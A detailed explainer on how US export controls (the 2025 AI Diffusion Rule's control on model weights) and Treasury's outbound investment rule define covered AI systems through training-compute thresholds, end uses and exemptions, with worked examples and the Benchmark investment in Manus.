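# How US export-control and outbound-investment rules define the AI systems they cover

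## Export controls, investment rules and training compute

US export controls restrict what people may send out of the country, and the newer outbound investment rules restrict where Americans may invest. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added the closed AI models trained with the most computation to its export-control list, and a Treasury Department rule restricting US investment in Chinese AI developers took effect. Both departments defined the AI systems they covered by an unusual measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, though Treasury also considered a system's purpose. Commerce never enforced its control and formally withdrew it in November 2026. Treasury's rule is still in force, but the department has proposed a replacement without compute thresholds.

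### What the two kinds of rule do

Under an export control, anyone who wants to send a listed item abroad needs a licence from the agency that keeps the list, unless the destination or an exception removes the need. For civilian items with possible military uses, that agency is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department. According to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rulebook it administers.

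The EAR still apply to an item after it has left the United States. They cover its export, its "reexport" from one foreign country to another, and its "transfer (in-country)", meaning a change of hands or of use inside a foreign country. A data-centre operator abroad can therefore need a US licence to sell controlled US chips to a buyer in the same country.

Exports that require a licence may still be allowed, and BIS usually announces in advance whether it is likely to approve applications. For advanced chips, the January 2025 framework set a presumption of approval until a country had used up its allocation, and a policy of denial after that. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, faced a presumption of denial for any quantity.

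The US programme regulating outbound investment began with Executive Order 14105 of 9 August 2023. The order, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (Biden, 2023), declared a national emergency over the advance of "countries of concern" in technologies critical to their military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and directed the Treasury to write regulations. It covers semiconductors, quantum technologies and AI. Its annex lists China, together with Hong Kong and Macau, as the only country of concern.

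Although China can raise capital at home, the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) justifies restricting investment on the grounds that American investors also lend young companies standing, help their managers, and improve their access to talent, customers and further funding. According to a notice on the American Economic Association's website, the United States already restricts exports to China of many of the technologies in question. US investment that helps Chinese firms build their own substitutes weakens those restrictions.

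The order set up two tiers of transactions. US persons may not enter into prohibited transactions. They may proceed with notifiable ones but must report them to the Treasury, whose June 2024 draft set the deadline at 30 days after the deal closes. "US person" includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States. The draft covered purchases of shares, some loans convertible into shares, joint ventures, new facilities and certain stakes in foreign funds, but exempted publicly traded securities. An investor does not normally wait for official clearance, as an exporter applying to BIS does. The investor must work out which tier the deal belongs to, and the consequences of a mistake can include civil and criminal penalties and a forced sale of the stake.

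### Why so much hangs on the definition

Neither scheme lists the companies that must obey it. If an American venture fund wants to buy a tenth of a start-up in Beijing, the fund's obligations depend mostly on what the start-up makes. The order restricts deals with a "covered foreign person", meaning a person or company of a country of concern that engages in listed activities. The start-up becomes one only if its AI system fits the regulatory description. Depending on that description, the fund must abandon the deal, file a report, or do nothing.

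An exporter may need a licence to copy a model to a server in another country if the model fits an entry on the control list. If the model falls just outside the entry, that entry imposes no duty, however similar the model is in practice to one the entry covers.

The definition also determines what people have to find out. Under the Treasury's draft, an investor could be liable for facts that a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" would have turned up, even if the investor never learned them. A test that depends on a start-up's private information, such as its intentions or the size of its training run, is harder to apply than one that depends on public facts. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports only about 100 notifications, for semiconductors and AI together, in the programme's first 21 months.

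### Model weights, open and closed

A language model is a very large calculation that predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Software turns text into numbers and combines them, mostly by multiplication and addition, with billions of stored numbers called weights. The weights start out close to random. To train the model, developers show it a stretch of text, compare its prediction with the token that follows, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over trillions of tokens.

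Anyone who has a trained model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help, or train it further for a purpose the developer did not intend. The weights are also stored in a file that can be copied like any other. These properties make them a natural target for export control, which covers software and technology as well as physical goods. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a law firm's client note, describes the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule as the first export control on AI model weights. The rule uses the word "parameters" for weights, and engineers use the two words almost interchangeably.

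The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights file and lets customers send requests to its servers, so customers receive the model's answers but not its weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. A licence requirement can do little to restrict a file that is already on thousands of computers around the world, and BIS did not apply its control to open-weight models.

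### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out in training a model. It is a quantity of work done. A chip's speed, by contrast, is a rate, in operations per second. For most language models a short formula gives a fair estimate:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

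Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion (10^11) parameters on 10 trillion (10^13) tokens would take about 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, operations.

For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, the formula should count only the parameters in use. It also leaves out any training after the main run on text. Developers commonly go on to train a model on examples of good answers, or let it attempt problems and reward its successes, and this adds more operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that "operations" under the AI Diffusion Rule included the arithmetic of later training as well as of "pre-training", the main run, so the legal count was broader than the formula's estimate in this respect.

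Regulators write their compute limits as powers of ten, which can hide how far apart the limits are. Each step up, such as from 10^24 to 10^25, means ten times as much computing. A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about three days for a training run of 10^24 operations, about a month for 10^25, and more than nine months for 10^26, the level at which the 2025 weight control began. To reach 10^26, the invented model would need nearly 17 times its original compute. Its developer could train it on about 167 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, or make both the model and its training text about four times as large.

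A threshold set at a power of ten also sorts models rather crudely. A limit of 10^26 operations separates a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations from one trained with 1.1 × 10^26, only about 22% more. It also groups the first model with one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about an eighth as many.

### Purpose or computing power

Federal law already defines AI, in section 9401(3) of Title 15 of the US Code, as any machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This general definition includes spam filters, so a rule meant for a narrower set of systems needs a further test.

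A definition by end use covers systems that their makers design or intend for particular work, such as military targeting or surveillance. It can include a small, cheap model that would fall below any compute threshold, but intentions are hard to prove, and a hospital and an army can use the same general-purpose model. A definition by compute is meant to select systems by capability. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* reports that BIS judged the amount of compute used in training to be a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. A developer can count the training operations before anyone uses the model. But better training methods produce stronger models with the same compute, so the proxy becomes less accurate as methods improve. A compute threshold also covers very large models built for harmless work.

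Executive Order 14105 expressly allowed the Treasury to limit the covered technologies by end use, and the department combined end-use limits with compute thresholds. Its June 2024 draft would have prohibited deals with developers of AI systems that were for certain end uses or were trained with more than a set amount of compute. Systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, had a separate threshold. Investors would have had to notify the Treasury of deals involving other end uses or a lower amount of compute. The Commerce Department based its export-control entry for model weights on training compute.

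### The sequence of rules

US agencies normally publish a proposed rule, which is not legally binding, collect comments and then issue a final rule. An interim final rule takes legal effect before the agency has finished considering comments. The Commerce Department used interim final rules both to create the export control on model weights and to remove it.

- 9 August 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14105.
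- October 2024: The Treasury issues its final rule on outbound investment, Part 850 of Title 31 of the Code of Federal Regulations. It takes effect on 2 January 2025.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Exporters have until 15 May to comply with most of it.
- 13 May 2025: Two days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) makes public an instruction to enforcement officials not to enforce the rule.
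- 18 December 2025: Congress enacts the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act, which gives the investment programme a basis in statute.
- 22 October 2026: The Treasury proposes Part 851 to replace Part 850, with comments due by 7 December.
- 19 November 2026: BIS formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, in a wider rule on remote access to advanced chips.

The control on model weights stayed in the regulations for the eighteen months between the May 2025 announcement and the formal rescission, even though the responsible agency had publicly promised not to apply it.

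### "Super intelligence" in the 2026 documents

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), uses the term "advanced SI models" instead of "advanced AI models". SI stands for "super intelligence". A footnote attributes the wording to Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and which directs federal agencies to use the new term in place of "artificial intelligence". Giella reports that the White House's stated reason is that the old name no longer adequately describes what the technology can do.

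The executive order defines "super intelligence" as whatever section 9401(3) already covers as AI, including spam filters. In the AI industry, the term usually means a still hypothetical intellect that exceeds human abilities. The law firm Wiley, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), adds that existing statutes and regulations keep their wording until amended. The new name therefore does not change the scope of any control, and Part 850 still refers to AI.

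Usage remains mixed. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal, issued three weeks after the order, still uses "artificial intelligence (AI)" to describe the investment programme. The definition could also change, because the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition of SI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). That period ended on 28 November, and any new statutory definition would need an act of Congress.

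## What counted as controlled model weights in the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule put model weights under export control by adding one entry to the Commerce Control List, the part of the Export Administration Regulations that sets out which items the Bureau of Industry and Security restricts. In the entry's Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, the list's term for technical information as opposed to equipment or software. The heading reads: "'Parameters' for an artificial intelligence model trained utilizing 10^26 or more 'operations.'" Three technical notes explain how to apply the terms "parameters" and "operations," and two further notes exclude some models from the entry, so a developer who read only the heading could easily misclassify a model.

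### Parameters and operations

"Parameters" meant any value that a model learns during training. The definition left out the model's architecture (the arrangement of its calculations), code and training data. BIS reasoned that architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reverse-engineer, whereas nobody can produce the weights of a leading model without thousands of advanced chips and months of training. The entry set no minimum number of parameters, so it covered even a small model if the developer had trained it for long enough.

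"Operations" meant the arithmetic of pre-training and of any later training, such as fine-tuning, in which a developer continues training a pre-trained model on a smaller and usually more specialised set of examples. The developer had to count both the forward pass, which produces a prediction, and the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. Collecting and curating the training data did not count, so a developer could improve a model by using a lot of computing to filter out duplicate or worthless web pages without adding to the legal total.

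BIS illustrated how to count training operations with the example of a single-layer network. The network connects I inputs to O outputs, so it has N = I × O weights. Training it on D data points takes 6ND operations, which matches the usual formula for language models. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, N is one million, and training on a billion data points takes 6 × 10^15 operations.

The rule required operations to be counted "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". For example, some developers calculate intermediate results twice to save memory, and the most natural reading is that the repeated arithmetic did not count.

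### Training on another model's output

Developers often train a model partly on synthetic data, meaning text generated by another model. If the rule had not accounted for this, a company could have used 8 × 10^25 operations to train a "teacher" model and 5 × 10^25 to train a "student" that learned from it, keeping each below the 10^26 threshold.

The third technical note closed that gap. It applied when more than ten per cent of the student model's training operations used unpublished data generated by a single teacher model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate that data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train the teacher.

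Suppose the teacher is a closed model that used 10^24 operations to write the data, and the student did a fifth of its training on that data. The student's legal total is 5 × 10^25 plus 8 × 10^25 plus 10^24, or 1.31 × 10^26, so the entry covers the student. If the student had done nine per cent of its training on that data, the total would be 5 × 10^25. If the share were still a fifth but the teacher were open-weight, the total would be 5.1 × 10^25.

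If several closed models supplied the data, the developer counted the training operations of only one of them, the one that had used the most. Different versions of a model, such as copies saved at different points in its training, counted as one model, and the developer could not count any training operation twice.

The note probably covered reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and then trains on its own successes, because earlier versions of the model generate the data. BIS did not mention that case or explain how a company that trained on the output of a competitor's closed model could find out the competitor's training compute, which developers of closed models seldom publish.

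### Published weights and the moving threshold

The entry did not cover weights that a developer had "published", however much compute was used to train them. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that criticises the rule, explains that export-control law treats technology as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The essay counts the open-weight Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen model families as examples. The rule's guidelines for data centres were also not to apply to, or prevent, the intentional publication of weights, data or code, according to AGORA's archive copy of the regulatory text, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

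BIS also wanted to spare closed models that were weaker than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. The second note to the entry turned this idea into a calculation:

1. Identify the most advanced published model, according to an aggregate of widely used benchmarks (standard tests of what models can do).
2. Estimate how many operations the most efficient published training methods would need to produce an equally capable model. Call this number F.
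3. If a closed model used fewer than F operations in training, it is outside the entry.

The effective threshold for a closed model was therefore 10^26 operations or F, whichever was larger. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the threshold was presumably 10^26 at first. If a later open-weight model had raised F to 3 × 10^26, the entry would no longer have covered closed models trained with between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 operations. BIS specified that better training methods could not lower F, so that a developer would not lose the exclusion merely because someone had published a more efficient technique.

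The note compares models by the number of operations used to train them, which is only a rough guide to how powerful they are. Some summaries of the rule describe a simpler test based on power itself. The law firm Thompson Hine (2025) told clients that closed models "less powerful" than the most advanced open-weight models were not controlled, even above 10^26 operations, and parts of BIS's explanatory preamble to the rule give the same impression.

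If F is 2 × 10^26, a company with secret, unusually efficient methods might train a closed model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations that beats every open model, and the note would exclude it from control. If F is 5 × 10^25, a badly trained closed model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations might be weaker than the best open model and still need a licence. The first case is more realistic. BIS wrote that proprietary advances let closed-model developers get more capability from the same amount of computing.

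Exporters could classify their own models, relying on BIS guidance or on any technical opinions published by the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. They could also ask BIS for a formal classification, which ArentFox Schiff suggested for exporters who found self-classification difficult. Self-classification is difficult because nobody can observe F directly, and the note does not list the benchmarks or provide a method for combining them or for estimating the compute needed to match a given score.

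### Closed models built on open ones

Many companies download an open-weight model, train it further for their own purposes and keep the result private. The first note to the entry gave such derived models an allowance. They stayed outside the entry unless the further training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25 per cent of F, whichever was higher:

allowance = the larger of 2.5 × 10^25 and 0.25 × F

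The percentage applied to F, not to the compute used to train the model the company had downloaded. The fixed figure, a quarter of 10^26 operations, set the allowance until F passed 10^26. Above that point, the allowance was 25% of F, so at an F of 4 × 10^26 it would have been 10^26 operations.

BIS described the permitted extra training as "relatively small". It is small compared with the training of a leading model, but far larger than ordinary fine-tuning. A developer with 10,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 72 days to use up 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

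A derived model that exceeded the allowance lost its special exclusion but did not automatically need a licence. The ordinary tests applied to its total compute, including the compute used to train the original open model. If that total was below 10^26 or below F, the model remained outside the entry.

### Why BIS controlled closed weights and spared open ones

BIS's first reason for controlling model weights was that anyone who stole them could more easily remove the safeguards developers build into their services to stop a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon. A country that copied only the architecture and code would still need thousands of advanced chips to train its own weights, and the same rule restricted those chips. Weights are also easy to copy and practically impossible to recall. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains an advanced model's weights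 once and may then have the model's full capabilities permanently.

BIS believed that smaller models did not justify a licence requirement because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. It expected the next generation, trained with about 10^26 operations, to be markedly more dangerous.

The argument about copying applies even more strongly to open weights, which anyone can download. But BIS concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". It judged that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones, partly because their developers had used less computing power. Open weights also allowed small research groups to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, governments to examine the risks for themselves, and small firms to build products such as translation software.

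BIS also cited a July 2024 report on open-weight models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, and promised that the government would keep monitoring the risks. BIS's reasoning depended on open models staying behind the best closed models. If open models caught up, F would rise and the control would cover almost nothing.

### Licences, exceptions and guarded data centres

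Exporters needed a licence to send weights covered by the entry to any country, or to transfer them within a foreign country. Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a "deemed export". BIS waived the new licence requirement for deemed exports to permanent employees of companies headquartered in the United States or a listed allied country. An American laboratory could therefore let a permanent employee with Indian or Chinese citizenship work on its weights without this licence.

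BIS would presumptively deny a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters outside 19 favoured places. These were the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland.

An exception named Artificial Intelligence Authorization let recipients headquartered in the listed places receive controlled weights without applying for a licence. They could hold the weights in any country except Macau and those under a US arms embargo, such as China and Russia, as long as the storage facility met BIS's security conditions. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, in most of the world only companies from the listed countries could store the weights, and only in data centres that met strict standards.

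Those standards, which AGORA reproduces in full, would have applied from 15 January 2026. They adapted the federal government's requirements for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data, and required a yearly check by an accredited outside assessor. Server areas could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Operators had to vet staff who entered unescorted, and were to exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an embargoed country.

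Other conditions required the operator to keep the weights file on machines that no other organisation used, and to limit how fast data could leave through every connection that might give someone access to the file. If an attacker could copy out the whole file through a connection in six months or less, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow, well-defined interface. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, that restriction would apply to any connection carrying about 63 kilobytes a second or more, a threshold far below the speed of ordinary home broadband.

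The definition also affected chip owners. Buyers who received advanced chips under the same exception had to certify that they would get BIS's permission before renting them to companies from outside the list to train 4E091 models.

### Weights trained outside the United States

BIS also claimed authority over some weights that had never been in the United States. Its "foreign direct product" rules extend the EAR to certain goods made abroad with American technology or equipment, and the AI Diffusion Rule added one for model weights. The regulation calls a data centre a "plant" and its chips and servers "major components". If those components were subject to the EAR and appeared in specified entries for advanced chips and computers, any 4E091 weights produced with them were also subject to the EAR.

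Under the rule, a company in Abu Dhabi that trained a closed model there with 2 × 10^26 operations on American-designed chips would need a US licence to transfer the weights to another Emirati firm nearby, and BIS would review the application under a presumption of denial. A French company with the same model could share the weights with a Swedish partner under the licence exception if the partner's facility met the security conditions.

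The weights remained under US jurisdiction even after further training on uncontrolled chips or quantization, which shrinks the file by storing each number less precisely. BIS maintained that nobody could train a model on more than 10^26 operations without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with US technology. If so, the foreign rule would have applied to a large share of the closed models of this size trained abroad. It would not have applied to a developer that used only chips outside US jurisdiction.

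A foreign company could also rent computing in the United States, train a model there and take the weights home. To address this, BIS added a "red flag" to its guidance for exporters. Cloud providers that helped to train a 4E091 model for a customer from outside the listed countries were to ask whether the customer meant to export it. If so, the provider had to apply for any required licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the red flag risked liability for aiding a violation. ArentFox Schiff warned that this could become "a vast expansion of the EAR" into training services sold within the United States.

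### Four cases

If an American company has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations and F is still below 10^26, the entry covers the model's weights. Copying them to a foreign server is an export. The company can use the exception to send the weights to a data centre it runs itself in Britain or Brazil, provided the site meets the security conditions. To send the weights to a Brazilian company, it needs a licence and should expect a refusal. The exception does not cover data centres in China, whoever runs them.

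**The company offers the same model online.** It keeps the weights in the United States, and foreign customers send requests over the internet. They receive answers but never the weights, so the company does not export the weights. BIS wrote that the rule imposed no new restrictions on applications or on application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections through which other software uses a model. If the company later copies the weights to a server in Brazil to give Brazilian customers faster answers, that copy is an export and the first case applies.

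**An open-weight model.** Another company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. The entry then no longer covers them, and anyone may send them anywhere under it. Before publication, sending them to a foreign partner could require a licence, as with any closed weights. The release may also change whether other companies need a licence. If this is now the best open model, and published methods could match it with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, F rises to that figure. A closed model trained with 1.3 × 10^26 operations then no longer needs a licence, but the closed model in the first case, at 2 × 10^26, still does.

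An insurer downloads that open model, fine-tunes it on claims documents with 10^24 operations and keeps the new weights private. With F at 1.5 × 10^26, the allowance is 3.75 × 10^25, so the insurer needs no licence even though the model's total compute is above 2 × 10^26. A technology company that adds 6 × 10^25 operations to the same model exceeds the allowance, and its total of 2.6 × 10^26 brings the weights into the entry. Adding the same amount to a small open model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations would also exceed the allowance, but the total of 6.4 × 10^25 would keep the weights outside the entry.

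### Unclear points and objections

BIS never enforced the rule, so it never had to settle the unclear points. Some of them came from differences between the preamble and the regulation. Only the regulatory text has legal force, and ArentFox Schiff used the figure in that text, 2.5 × 10^25, for derived models.

| Point | Preamble | Regulatory text |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | "More than" 10^26 operations in some passages, "10^26 or more" in another | 10^26 or more |
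| Allowance for further training of an open model | 2 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent, whichever is higher | 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent, whichever is higher |
| Licence applications | Presumption of denial for every application in one passage, presumption of approval for listed countries in another | Presumption of denial for recipients with headquarters outside the list, and no stated presumption for others |
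| Warning to cloud providers | Concerns US subsidiaries of companies from outside the list | Concerns any customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent outside the list |

Law firms gave clients different accounts of the licensing policy. ArentFox Schiff reported a presumption of approval for the listed countries, while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) described a presumption of denial without distinguishing between countries. The difference would have affected few shipments, since most recipients from the listed countries could have used the exception.

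The notes on synthetic data and on derived models do not make clear how they apply together. For example, a start-up might take a small open model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations and add 10^24 operations of training on text from a closed model that took 2 × 10^26. That text accounts for a fifth of the training, so the start-up must add the closed model's compute, and its legal total passes 2 × 10^26. Whether it needs a licence then depends on whether the closed model's compute also counts as "additional training" of the open one. If it does, the start-up has far exceeded its allowance for such training; if not, it has used only a twenty-fifth of it. The ambiguity matters because training small open models on the output of stronger closed ones is common and cheap.

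A threshold of this kind also requires developers to count computational operations the same way. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites the weight control as an example of a legal duty that depends on such counts, and proposes seven principles for counting.

Other critics objected to the approach itself. BIS received 67 public comments on the rule, according to its Federal Register record. In one, Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, called the regulation and its compute threshold "misguided". *The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions, especially the one for published weights, made the control "largely symbolic".

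That criticism goes too far for January 2025. According to BIS, no known open model exceeded the threshold then, so the exemption released nothing that the entry would otherwise have covered. But the criticism is right that the exemption had an odd result. A company that could not get a licence to give its weights to one vetted hospital group in Brazil could have published them for the whole world without asking BIS. BIS relied on commercial interest to prevent this, noting that developers of the most advanced closed models guarded their weights closely.

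## What it means to develop an AI system under Treasury's 2024 rule

The Commerce Department's control on model weights applied only above a very high compute threshold. By contrast, the definition of "AI system" in the Treasury Department's outbound investment rule, Part 850, covers a large share of everyday software. But the rule restricts investment only in Chinese companies that develop such systems, and only when the system also meets a test based on its purpose or its training compute. If a company builds products on other companies' models, whether an American may invest in it can depend on what "develop" means.

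### The definition of an AI system

Section 850.202 has two parts. The first adapts the statutory definition of AI in section 9401(3) by way of President Biden's October 2023 executive order. The statutory definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The first part of the rule covers a machine-based system that takes in data about a real or virtual environment, turns the data into a model through automated statistical analysis, and uses the model to classify, predict, recommend or decide.

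The second part adds any "data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that runs wholly or partly on such a system. The email program containing the spam filter is therefore also an AI system, as is a phone that unlocks by recognising its owner's face.

Several commenters on the draft that the Treasury published in July 2024 thought this definition far too broad. One complained that it did not separate products that threaten national security from those that do not. Others wanted the second part deleted, and one asked for an exemption for medical systems. The Treasury kept both parts. It reasoned that even an application running on someone else's model could help a foreign military or intelligence service if it met one of the rule's other tests. A comparison of the draft and final texts by the law firm WilmerHale shows that the definition barely changed. The Treasury dealt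 with the complaints by adding notes elsewhere in the rule that limit what counts as developing a system.

### From the definition to a legal duty

The definition restricts nothing by itself. A US person planning one of the covered types of deal has five questions to answer:

1. Is the target a "person of a country of concern"? A company is one if China is its place of incorporation, headquarters or principal place of business, or if Chinese citizens, companies or state bodies together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power.
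2. Does the target work on an AI system?
3. Does it develop that system, or only use or resell it?
4. Does the system meet an end-use test, such as military use or mass surveillance, or a compute test? The compute tests start above 10^23 operations for notification and above 10^25 for prohibition, or 10^24 if the training data are mainly biological sequences.
5. Did the investor know these facts at the time of the deal, or could it have found them out?

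If the answer to any of the first four questions is no, the AI provisions do not apply. A Shenzhen shopping-app company that trains its own small recommendation model develops an AI system, but the system meets neither an end-use test nor a compute test. A Shanghai hotel chain that licenses a very large chatbot uses an AI system without developing it, so the chatbot's training compute does not matter.

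A parent company outside China can become a covered foreign person through a stake in a covered Chinese business if that business accounts for more than half of the parent's revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses. A deal that would otherwise need only a notification is prohibited if the target is on one of several US government lists, such as BIS's Entity List.

The test is based on what the target company is doing at the time of the deal. The Treasury explained that a young company experimenting with a covered system is already engaged in a covered activity, even if the system is not yet in its business plan. A company that has not started developing such a system can also be covered if it raises American money for the specific purpose of doing so, because the Treasury regards such deals as evasion.

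### What counts as developing

Section 850.211 defines "develop" as taking part in any stage of work before serial production. Its examples include design, "substantive modification", design research, testing prototypes, integration design and layouts. These terms suit manufacturing, where designing a product and making it in quantity are separate jobs. Software has no close equivalent of serial production, so almost any technical work on an AI system could qualify. Part 850 restricts deals with companies that "develop or produce" some chipmaking equipment, but for AI systems it mentions only companies that develop them.

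The draft, read together with the second part of the AI-system definition, arguably treated a company that connected a chatbot to its booking software as doing "integration design" on an AI system. Commenters pointed out that technology firms now commonly add AI to their existing products without building the AI themselves.

The Treasury responded by adding two notes to the definitions of both notifiable and prohibited transactions. Note 2 covers applications that run on a third party's model. The company behind such an application develops an AI system only if it designs or substantively modifies the underlying model, or does similar work on it. Building the screens, databases and instructions around an unaltered model is not enough. The Treasury's one example of a modification that would count is removing the model's safeguards.

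Under Note 3, a company may customise, configure or fine-tune a third party's model "strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use" without becoming a covered foreign person on that basis alone. The note gives "not for sale or licensing" as its example of non-commercial use, so a Chinese insurer that fine-tunes a model to sort its own claims probably qualifies, even though insurance is a commercial business. The exclusion does not extend to government intelligence, mass surveillance, military use, digital forensics, penetration testing (trying to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses) or the control of robots. Ordinary cybersecurity is an end use that can make a deal notifiable, but it is not on this list, so a bank could fine-tune a model to protect its own network and stay within the exclusion.

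The notes leave many cases unsettled between the insurer and the company that strips out safeguards. Many start-ups fine-tune an open-weight model and sell the result. They cannot use Note 3, because they sell the product, and the rule does not explain how much fine-tuning amounts to "substantive modification". Note 3 suggests that at least some commercial fine-tuning counts, since Treasury would otherwise have had little need to exclude fine-tuning for internal use.

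If the start-up's work does count as development, its total includes the compute used to train the model it began with. A commenter feared that developers would split their training into smaller pieces, and the Treasury replied that the thresholds refer to combined compute. The total for a system made from several pre-trained models includes the training of each, and the total for a model that learns from another model includes the training of both. Suppose a start-up spends 10^21 operations fine-tuning an open model that took 5 × 10^24 to train. Its own work is one part in 5,000 of the total, which is about fifty times the notification threshold. Part 850 has no equivalent to the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance for developers of such models, which was at least 2.5 × 10^25 operations.

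### What an investor has to find out

Under the final rule, an investor's "knowledge" includes actual knowledge, awareness that something is highly probable, and "reason to know", which can include anything a reasonable and diligent inquiry would have revealed.

When the Treasury judges an investor's inquiry, it considers what the investor asked, which written assurances the investor sought from the target, and what efforts the investor made to obtain public and non-public information. It also considers whether the investor used commercial databases and whether it deliberately avoided learning something. The investor must compare the target's answers with other available information, but does not have to read everything ever published about the target.

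Venture capital investors told the Treasury that deals move quickly, that much of the public material is not in English, and that they would often have to rely on answers they could not verify. They asked for a safe harbour, meaning guaranteed protection for anyone who followed set steps, or at least for a model list of questions. The Treasury declined both, and also declined to publish a list of covered companies. It argued that deals vary too much for fixed requirements, and that judging investors only on information they already had, as one commenter proposed, could encourage "purposeful blindness".

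The Treasury did make smaller concessions. Under the final text, it must weigh the "totality of relevant facts and circumstances", which allows for the difficulty of investigating a company in China. Investors generally need to question only the parties to the deal, though they may have to look further to establish who owns the target. The Treasury also removed references to an investor's legal counsel after a commenter objected that this wording could lead the Treasury to attribute a lawyer's knowledge to the client.

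Cases are difficult when a target will not disclose how it trained its model. Under the rule, refusals and evasive answers are possible warning signs, but a refusal does not by itself prove that the investor had reason to know. Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou declines to give its training compute but has published a technical report describing a model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 5 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × (3 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^23 operations, nine times the notification threshold. An investor that ignored the report would probably have had reason to know that the model exceeded the threshold. If the start-up had published nothing, the investor could cite its unanswered questions as evidence of diligence, but the Treasury could treat the lack of answers as a warning sign.

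The Treasury suggests that investors obtain a written assurance when facts are hard to establish and there are no warning signs. An unsupported assurance from an evasive company may therefore count for little. If an investor makes a proper inquiry and still does not learn the fact that would make the deal a covered transaction, the deal is not covered. But if the investor later gains actual knowledge of that fact, it must notify the Treasury.

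Investors cannot ask the Treasury to settle the matter in advance. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (May 2026), a law firm's note to clients, reported that the Treasury had no procedure for advisory opinions on outbound deals, although the COINS Act had instructed it to create one.

### Benchmark's investment in Manus

In spring 2025, about four months after Part 850 took effect, the Silicon Valley venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind an AI agent named Manus. Benchmark did not notify the Treasury. An agent is software that carries out a task in many steps without a person directing each one, and Manus could do lengthy research or build a website.

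On 9 May, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that Treasury had sent Benchmark an inquiry, in effect asking whether the new restrictions covered its investment in Manus and, if not, why not. Several American law firms had already advised Benchmark that the restrictions did not apply. They argued that Manus was a "wrapper", a product built around existing models from Anthropic, Alibaba and possibly others, and that the company was not technically based in China.

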